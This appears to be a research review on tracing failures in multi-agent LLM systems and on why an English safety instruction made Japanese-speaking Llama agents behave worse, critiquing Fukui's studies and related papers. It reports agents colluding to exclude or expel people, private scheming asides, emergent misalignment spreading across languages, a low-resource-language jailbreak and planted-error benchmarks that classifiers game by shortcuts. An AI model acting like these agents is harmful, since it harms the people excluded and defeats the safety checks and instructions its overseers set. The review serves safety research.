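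*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) examines each handoff to check whether the receiving agent used its input correctly. In one example, a program correctly finds that Braintree and Honolulu are the US presidents' birthplaces that lie farthest apart. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ends up in the final answer. Searching for the first appearance of "Quincy" would identify the right agent here, but a method also has to recognize when an agent has only repeated an error it received.

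Who&When contains 126 short logs, with about nine steps on average, and 58 long ones with about 52.

| Accuracy on Who&When | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakish and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Guo and colleagues, Jev | 66.7% | 54.0% | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Luo and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.4% | 52.4% | 65.5% | 32.8% |

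Luo and colleagues gave the model the correct answer to each task and the others didn't, so the results aren't directly comparable. The three methods also found the right step in 17, 18 and 19 of the 58 long logs, which is too close to show which method is best. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also claims the best step accuracy on both parts of the dataset.

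Much of the progress since 2025 comes from better models. Claude Opus 5 found the right step in 46.4% of the short logs when it read only the raw text, and the graph added about nine points. Long logs remain difficult. On another dataset of 1,140 logs averaging 156 steps, Luo and colleagues found the exact step at most 23.6% of the time and came within five steps 36.2% of the time.

Agent accuracy is higher than step accuracy partly because there are fewer agents than steps, and partly because an answer with the right agent but the wrong step still counts as correct for agent accuracy. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o identified the right agent in 59.8% of the long logs but the right step in only 6.9%. Someone who used its answers to choose which message to edit for a replay would usually choose the wrong one.

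#### Planted errors and uncertain labels

Researchers can avoid manual labelling by planting an error in a successful run, since they then know where it is. Who&When Pro, as *ReCast* (2026) describes it, contains 12,326 failed runs made this way. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that the planting can leave traces. In 310 of 311 runs from one text-game system, the log contained no reasoning after the planted error. Picking the last step with any reasoning therefore located the error 99.7% of the time, regardless of what the reasoning contained. Models trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%, then lost between 31 and 99 points when the researchers filled in reasoning for the later steps.

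A method's score on planted errors may also be a poor guide to how well it finds natural ones. On a dataset with both kinds, Xu and Gao's simple word classifier found 65.7% of the planted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. Guo and colleagues removed the fields that gave away planted errors, and their method still found 80.9% of them in runs of a system called Magentic-One. It found only 31.0% of the natural errors in Who&When's runs of the same system, although differences in tasks and length could explain part of the gap.

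Labels for natural errors are less certain. Before Chen and colleagues' annotators discussed the cases, their agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A judge model that disagrees with such a label may sometimes be right.

Replays could settle some of these disputes, but automated replays have helped only a little so far. When Chen and colleagues let a model rerun the system from the steps it suspected, step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more runs out of 220. The model chose those steps from the log before replaying, so replaying couldn't help much if the right step wasn't among them. Luo and colleagues say they haven't tested whether correcting the steps they name would make the runs succeed.

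#### Japanese logs and alignment failures

These studies don't report accuracy by language in their main results, so they don't show how well a judge would find the faulty step in a Japanese log. Some methods may also work poorly on mixed-language systems. Luo and colleagues link steps partly by matching identical words, but a Japanese note that paraphrases an English tool output shares few words with it, and matching identical words would miss the link between "Sato" and 佐藤.

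Most of the research also concerns ability rather than alignment. Who&When uses questions with known answers and counts a run as failed when the final answer is wrong. At the phone company, a reply may fail because of what it leaves out, even if every sentence in it is accurate. A judge that looks for a factual mistake might blame the contract agent for an unimportant slip. The company would have to tell the judge which instruction the group broke.

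Before relying on such a judge, the company could test it on the runs whose causes are already known from replays. The test should include English runs too, because a judge that works well only in English would make Japanese failures seem harder to trace than they are.

### Tracing a failure inside the models

A replay can show that a message matters but not how it leads the agent that reads it to misbehave. Lee and colleagues propose tracing the agent's internal computations, which could show how this happens. They illustrate what such an analysis might find with a hypothetical scenario in which two agents discuss whether to exclude a group of people from a forum and agree to do so. The cause is an attention head (a component that carries information from earlier words to the current one) that copies the other agent's last harmful word. When a researcher dampens this copying, the agents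 no longer decide to exclude the group.

Activation patching, one of the techniques they recommend, resembles a replay in which the change happens inside the model. At the phone company, researchers would run the reply agent on the sorting agent's note twice, once with the phrase "try to keep this customer" and once without it. They would then copy one component's internal values from the first run into the second. If the second reply now leaves out free cancellation, that component carries at least some of the phrase's influence.

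Lee and colleagues want researchers to document each finding on a "mechanism card" that lists the components involved, the evidence, testable predictions and suggested places to intervene. Researchers would first suppress the behaviour temporarily by adjusting the model's internal activity. If that worked, they would retrain only the components responsible and then check for side effects. Checking for side effects matters in multi-agent systems because a component that copies another agent's harmful words may also pass on another agent's warning.

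The paper cites Soligo and others as evidence that such interventions can work. They removed toxic behaviour by subtracting a pattern linked to misalignment from a model's internal activity. That result concerns individual models, whereas in a group researchers must also trace the effect through the messages that other agents read and answer. Lee and colleagues concede that this analysis becomes computationally demanding for large groups.

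Fukui's Japanese result would be a suitable case for patching, because the weights of Llama 3.3 70B are public. Researchers could compare an agent's internal activity at turn 4 with and without the safety instruction and look for the components that produce the extra asides. Because a single run contains 150 messages, it would make sense to use ordinary replays first to find the messages that change what the group does, and then patch only those.

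## Separating rival causes and testing a remedy

Replaying a conversation can show which message a failure depends on, but not why the agents write that message, or act on it, more often in Japanese than in English. Different causes need different repairs. If the phone company's agents had too little safety training in Japanese, the company may need another model. If the agents neglect instructions written in English, the company may only need to have those instructions translated.

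### Six explanations for a language difference

According to Fukui, most research on multilingual safety assumes that models are less safe outside English because developers gave them less safety training in other languages. Fukui cites an attack on GPT-4 in which Yong and colleagues made harmful requests in low-resource languages and succeeded 79% of the time. Yong and colleagues ask researchers to create more safety training data in other languages, which would help if too little training is the cause.

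Fukui instead blames the conventions of speech that a model learns from its training text. On this account, Japanese web text is often indirect, deferential and aimed at consensus, so agents working in Japanese respond to a safety instruction by appealing for harmony instead of confronting anyone. This could explain why an instruction does harm, whereas a lack of safety training more naturally explains why it merely helps less.

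Fukui also concedes that the agents may have trouble applying an English instruction in a Japanese conversation, which this section calls friction. Seah and colleagues found another cause in their own tests, where translation errors made some tasks impossible. Scoring can also produce a difference, as with the honorific that distorted Fukui's word counts. Or a difference may be specific to one model, as Fukui concludes about the Japanese reversal.

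Worse scores in Japanese fit all six explanations, so replicating that result wouldn't help distinguish between them. A useful test changes one suspected cause and holds the others constant.

| Explanation | Condition that would test it | Result it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Less safety training in Japanese | Train the same model further on safe answers in Japanese | The gap between the languages shrinks |
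| Conventions of speech | Tell Japanese agents to speak bluntly, and English agents to be indirect and seek consensus | The safety instruction helps more in Japanese and less in English |
| Friction from a foreign-language instruction | Swap the languages, so that Japanese groups get a Japanese instruction and English groups get it too | The instruction helps Japanese groups and does less for English ones |
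| Translation faults | Have native speakers rewrite the scenario and personas | The gap changes with the wording |
| Scoring artefacts | Have bilingual raters score the same transcripts | The gap shrinks although the conduct is the same |
| One model's peculiarity | Use several other models that demonstrably respond to the instruction | The effect doesn't recur |

Several causes can operate at once, so if a gap shrinks by half in one of these tests, another cause may also contribute. The test of speech conventions is closest to Fukui's proposal for future work, which is to change specific features of the conversation rather than the whole language. An easier first step would use Fukui's existing data. The share of protective messages that appealed to harmony ranged from about 40% to 95% across the 16 languages, and anyone with the data could check whether languages with a higher share also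 had larger rises in CPI.

### The instruction that stayed in English

The Japanese reversal could be due to friction between an English safety instruction and a Japanese conversation. Fukui lists the instruction among the translated materials in one passage of the methods, but says in three others, including the one with its full text, that it was in English for every language. No condition paired a Japanese safety instruction with a Japanese conversation. Fukui acknowledges this and calls friction "a simpler, more parsimonious account" than his own.

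Some of the published figures fit friction well. In Study 2, the instruction lowered the CPI by 1.03 in English, the only language in which the instruction and the conversation matched. In the other 15 languages, it lowered the CPI by only 0.11 on average, although the fall in Spanish was 1.04. But the same pattern would appear if Llama had received more safety training in English, so these figures can't separate the two explanations.

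Fukui's explanation depends on the instruction making Japanese agents speak protectively more often. The main text reports 1.63 times as many protective words with the instruction as without it, but the supplement gives a ratio of 1.02, based on averages of 263.7 and 258.2 words per run. If the supplement is right, the instruction had almost no effect on protective speech in Japanese, so there was little extra talk of harmony that could have caused harm. The English ratios also differ, at 2.41 in the main text and 1.28 in the supplement, but both are higher than the corresponding Japanese ratios.

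Friction also has a weakness as an explanation, because agents that fail to apply an instruction should behave as if they had never received it, which would leave the CPI unchanged rather than raise it. This weakness is less serious because the evidence for a smaller benefit in Japanese is much stronger than the evidence for harm.

Translation faults are a less likely cause of the reversal in Japanese than of the results in other languages. The supplement describes the Japanese scenario as the original, so Study 1's Japanese groups may have had the more natural text. In Study 2, a language model translated the material, and Fukui repaired formatting errors in the Korean, Turkish and Chinese files by hand.

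#### The missing experiment

A researcher could test friction directly by running Llama in Japanese with different texts in the system prompt. One of them should be a neutral English text as long as the safety instruction, such as a description of the facility's meals, in case any block of English disturbs a Japanese conversation. These are the changes in CPI to expect, compared with groups that get no added text:

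| Text added to the system prompt | If friction is the cause | If speech conventions are the cause | If any block of English is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety instruction in English | Rises or stays the same | Rises | Rises |
| Safety instruction in Japanese | Falls | Rises | Doesn't rise |
| Neutral text in English | Stays the same | Stays the same | Rises |

The second row separates friction from speech conventions. The researcher would need about 64 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two of these conditions. Fukui's studies had 10 to 15 runs per condition. Adding English conversations with a Japanese instruction would complete the four-cell design described earlier.

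### Web text and power distance

Fukui offers two pieces of evidence against a lack of training and for culture. Neither can carry much weight.

The first check, on corpus size, split the languages at the median amount of web text. This split matched the rising and falling groups in 10 of 16 cases (p = .619), and Fukui concludes that corpus size doesn't account for the pattern.

With only 16 languages, the check was unlikely to find a significant result. Even 12 matches out of 16 would have given a p-value of about .13, and only 14 or more would have been significant. Splitting the languages into halves also discards most of the information, because it treats a fall of 0.13 in Swedish like a fall of 1.03 in English. Fukui also counts Russian among the languages with smaller corpora, which is odd because Russian is one of the most common languages on the web.

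More importantly, the amount of web text in a language doesn't measure how much safety training a model received in that language. A developer can collect a lot of Japanese text and still write nearly all its examples of safe behavior in English. Outsiders rarely know how many of these examples a model saw in each language, but they can measure how often it refuses single harmful prompts in each language. Comparing those refusal rates with the changes in CPI would be a better test of this explanation.

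The evidence for a cultural cause is a correlation between power distance and the rise in DI (r = 0.474, p = .064, 95% confidence interval −0.028 to 0.785). Power distance is Geert Hofstede's measure of how far people with less power accept that others have more. Fukui expected agents to obey a safety instruction more readily in the languages of deferential societies, but with more inner conflict.

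Fukui calls the hypothesis "supported by criterion" because the correlation exceeded the preregistered threshold of 0.3. But with 16 languages, two unrelated measures would exceed that threshold about 13% of the time. Fukui also chose power distance after seeing a correlation of 0.563 in the first stage of the study. Individualism, which he had used to select the languages, had done worse in that stage. He registered the threshold 17 minutes before the second stage began. The final slopes presumably include the first-stage runs, so he tested the hypothesis partly on the data that had led him to it.

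Even a solid correlation would be weak evidence about the reversal, because it would involve the DI and not the CPI. As explained earlier, a steeper rise in DI can also be a sign that the instruction worked. In Japanese, the DI rose by 0.44, less than the average of 0.61.

The measure is also crude because it gives each language the score of a single country, so Portuguese gets Brazil's score and English gets that of the United States. Languages from high-scoring countries may also differ from English in script or grammar, or models may have had less safety training in them, and 16 languages are too few to separate these possible causes.

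### Checking that the instruction took hold

Neither GPT-4o-mini nor Qwen3-Next-80B showed the reversal in Study 4, so it may be peculiar to Llama. These models would also show no reversal if they ignored the safety instruction, a possibility that a manipulation check is meant to rule out.

For his check, Fukui divided the number of protective words with the instruction by the number without it. He decided in advance that the ratio had to exceed 1.2. Both models passed in a pilot with three runs per condition, then failed in all four cells of the main experiment.

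| Protective words with the instruction, relative to without | Japanese | English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.99 | 1.17 |

Fukui interprets the failures as showing how each model handles safety instructions, but admits that the instruction may not have influenced these models at all. The agents may also have followed it in ways that the word list misses, or they may already have spoken so protectively that the instruction could add little. Any of these could explain why no reversal appeared, so Study 4 doesn't establish whether other models are immune to it.

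The improvement in GPT-4o-mini's scores is inconclusive. Its CPI and DI fell in both languages, and because the two scores sum to twice the z-score for private asides, its agents must have used fewer asides. But they used very few to begin with. In the Japanese groups with the instruction, Fukui's program found 12 in about 1,500 messages. With so few asides, a difference in formatting could easily have caused the change.

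Refusal rates suggest that the instruction had little effect on GPT-4o-mini in Japanese. The instruction tells agents not to take part in coercion or exclusion, but fully instructed GPT-4o-mini groups refused 0% of the time when asked to expel someone into the cold. Qwen's groups refused 3.8% of the time and Llama's 57.3%. Without refusal rates for uninstructed groups, it is unclear how much the instruction contributed, but Llama, the only model with a reversal, refused far more often than the others.

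#### A better check

Protective words make a poor manipulation check because they are also part of the CPI, so the check and the result aren't independent. A better check would be to copy a run partway through and ask an agent in the copy which rules it has to follow, which leaves the original run undisturbed. The phone company could ask its reply agent, in Japanese, what it must tell a customer who wants to leave. If the agent states the rule correctly but still leaves out free cancellation, the omission probably wasn't caused by misunderstanding the English prompt.

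Comparing languages also requires checking that agents used the language they were assigned. In Study 2 they did, keeping to it more than 99.5% of the time in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet.

#### More models, but a different question

Fukui has since compared four models in *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (2026), using more than 600 simulations in Japanese and English. All the agents had the safety instruction, and some also received bare ethical rules, ethical rules with reasons, or a description of the agent as a virtuous character. In Llama's Japanese groups, bare rules raised the DI, adding reasons lowered it again, and the character description raised it. GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-Next-80B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't show this pattern.

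This supports the view that Llama is unusual. The measure is also better than in Study 4, because agents mark their private thoughts themselves. But Fukui calls the Llama result a full replication, although the 242 Llama runs came from his earlier work and apparently include the data that suggested the three hypotheses. Only the 360 runs with the other models were new. Because every agent had the safety instruction, the study also can't show whether that instruction raises the CPI in Japanese.

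### Telling agents to use names

If Japanese agents do harm by appealing to the whole group instead of defending individuals, telling them to address individuals should help. Fukui tested this in Study 3, with 180 runs of Llama. He instructed agents to address people by name when protecting them and to consider what each person needed. He borrowed the idea from group therapy for offenders, where participants must address each other by name and respond to what a particular person did rather than to what everybody should feel.

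The first phase had 120 runs, 15 for each combination of condition and language. These are the averages from the supplement, with the naming instruction in Japanese:

| Average score | No instructions | Safety instruction | Safety and naming instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPI, Japanese groups | −0.670 | −0.120 | +0.434 |
| CPI, English groups | +1.579 | −0.862 | +0.489 |
| DI, Japanese groups | −0.808 | +0.288 | +1.120 |
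| DI, English groups | −1.627 | +0.493 | +1.063 |

The Japanese agents did use more names. Their group words per reference to an individual fell from 309.5 to 42.9, although the honorific error may distort both figures. Yet the CPI didn't fall, and the DI rose to its highest level in the four studies. The rise in the Japanese CPI could be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval for Hedges' g runs from −0.414 to 1.156.

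In English, the naming instruction failed its manipulation check because the number of group words per individual reference rose from 39.1 to 71.2 instead of falling. The English CPI still got much worse (g = +1.61 in the supplement), although the main text describes the English differences as small.

Fukui concludes that the treatment caused the disease. The Japanese scores can be taken apart to see what changed. Adding the naming instruction raised the CPI by 0.554 and the DI by 0.832. The average of the two, 0.69, is the change in asides. Half the difference between them, 0.14, is how much protective speech gained on sexual content. The whole rise in the Japanese CPI therefore came from asides, while the words themselves became slightly more protective. (The main text gives −0.210 instead of +0.288 for the DI with the safety instruction alone, which leads to the same conclusion.)

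The Japanese groups with both instructions produced 151 asides in 15 runs. The comparable groups in Study 1, with only the safety instruction, produced 134, or about one fewer per run. The remedy helped on one measure of conduct, which was how often groups refused when the authority imposed silence at turn 14. Groups with the naming instruction refused 62.5% of the time, compared with 37.6% for groups without it.

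Fukui also tested friction by giving other Japanese groups the naming instruction in English. The CPI was almost the same in English (+0.440) as in Japanese (+0.434). This is only weak evidence against friction, because the naming instruction is two sentences long and the much longer safety instruction was in English both times.

The design has no group with only the naming instruction and no group with an irrelevant addition of the same length. Either group would help show whether naming people causes the extra asides or any longer list of demands would.

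#### Ten instructed agents against two

The second phase tested whether two agents who use names can change a group of ten. It had 60 runs, 45 of them in Japanese. According to the main text, the Japanese groups differed like this:

| Japanese groups | Agents with the safety instruction | Agents with the naming instruction | Average CPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 0 | 0 | −0.674 |
| Comparison group | 2 | 0 | +0.219 |
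| Group with two naming agents | 10 | 2 | +0.455 |

Fukui compares the last two rows and finds a rise of 0.236, which could easily be due to chance. But the rows differ in both the naming instruction and the number of agents with the safety instruction, which is eight higher in the bottom row. In Study 1, going from two to ten agents with the safety instruction raised the Japanese CPI by 1.345. If the same happened here, the naming instruction may have prevented most of that rise, so the comparison can't show whether it helped or harmed.

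According to the supplement, however, the other eight agents in the bottom row had no safety instruction. If so, the comparison is fair and shows no clear effect. If the main text is correct instead, the comparison would have been fair with an added group, run in the same phase, in which all ten agents had the safety instruction and none had the naming instruction.

The same uncertainty affects the finding that the use of names didn't spread. The groups with two naming agents had 113.3 group words per individual reference, and the comparison groups had 114.0. But 113.3 would be a considerable improvement on the ratio of 309.5 in the first phase, in groups where all ten agents had only the safety instruction.

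Fukui also scored the two naming agents separately and found a CPI of +1.735, compared with +0.135 for the other eight (p = .054). He calls this roughly 13 times higher, but the ratio means little because a score of zero represents the average, not an absence of bad conduct. The two groups also differed in their personas, because Fukui rotated the naming instruction through only the first six positions. The last four personas, including the security guard and the nurse, were therefore always in the comparison group. Rotating the instruction through all ten positions would have avoided this.

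Fukui concludes from Study 3 that adding instructions to a system prompt is unlikely to solve failures that depend on language. That conclusion is broad, given that the study tested one instruction in one model. He never tried translating the safety instruction into Japanese, which is the simplest remedy and should work if friction is the cause.

### Causes and remedies in training

Fukui suggests that developers may have to change the training instead. Recent experiments show that training in one language can affect safety in others.

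Some of this evidence concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad examples starts to misbehave in unrelated ways. Betley and others discovered it in models they had trained to write insecure code. *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment*, a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), examines whether it spreads between languages. The researchers trained Tiny Aya models, which have 3.35 billion parameters, on harmful English texts and tested them in English and seven other languages, including Portuguese and Yoruba.

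The misalignment spread to every language, but unevenly. The researchers found what appears to be a shared direction inside the network, a pattern of internal activity that goes with misaligned answers in any language. The damage was greatest in the languages whose internal representations overlapped most with this pattern. The abstract gives no rates, so the size of the differences is unclear.

This complicates the explanation based on safety training. A model can behave badly in Yoruba because of something it learned in English, so a failure in one language doesn't prove that training data in that language caused it. The same English training can also affect the model's behavior in two other languages differently, depending on how much of its internal processing each shares with English.

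*The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma-3 models on ordinary, harmless data in nine languages changed their safety by different amounts across languages and models. General ability didn't predict these changes. Training in languages other than English often altered the models' internal activity less than training in English, but it tended to make them either too compliant or too ready to refuse.

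If the phone company trains its reply agent on old customer e-mails, even harmless ones, it should therefore repeat the safety test in both languages. The uneven results also make it plausible that an effect such as Llama's reversal comes from a peculiarity of one model.

#### Safety training across languages

A remedy in *Who Bridges Safety?* uses the parts of a model that several languages share. The researchers first looked for safety pathways, small sets of connections across a model's layers that its safe behavior depends on. They found that languages with plenty of training data share a few of these pathways with other languages. Models were already safer in the languages that shared more pathways, and they lost more safety in those languages when the researchers blocked the shared pathways.

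The training then works as follows, according to *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026):

1. Take harmful requests and suitable safe answers in a language with plenty of data.
2. Translate both into the language that needs better protection.
3. Train the model on the two versions together, changing few of its parameters, so that requests in the weaker language use the shared pathways.

On two base models, this method gave the lowest average attack success rate of those compared. The tests covered languages including Chinese, Korean, Bengali and Swahili. Because the method translates its training data, it can't supply examples of dangers that exist only locally, such as the Korean deposit fraud described earlier.

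These three papers measure how a model answers requests and describe no tests in groups of agents, so they don't show whether a model with better safety training in Japanese would object when a colleague proposes something improper. Results from single agents may be a poor guide to groups, since Shen and colleagues found that switching to a newer model greatly changed the conduct of AI organizations in two of three settings while barely changing that of single agents.

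This kind of training would also test the first explanation in the table of causes. The phone company could run its current model and a version with extra Japanese safety training, each alone and in the group of three, in English and in Japanese. At 100 runs for each of the eight combinations, the test would take 800 runs. If the extra training reduced failures for the lone agent but not for the group, the company should look for the remaining cause in what the agents tell each other.
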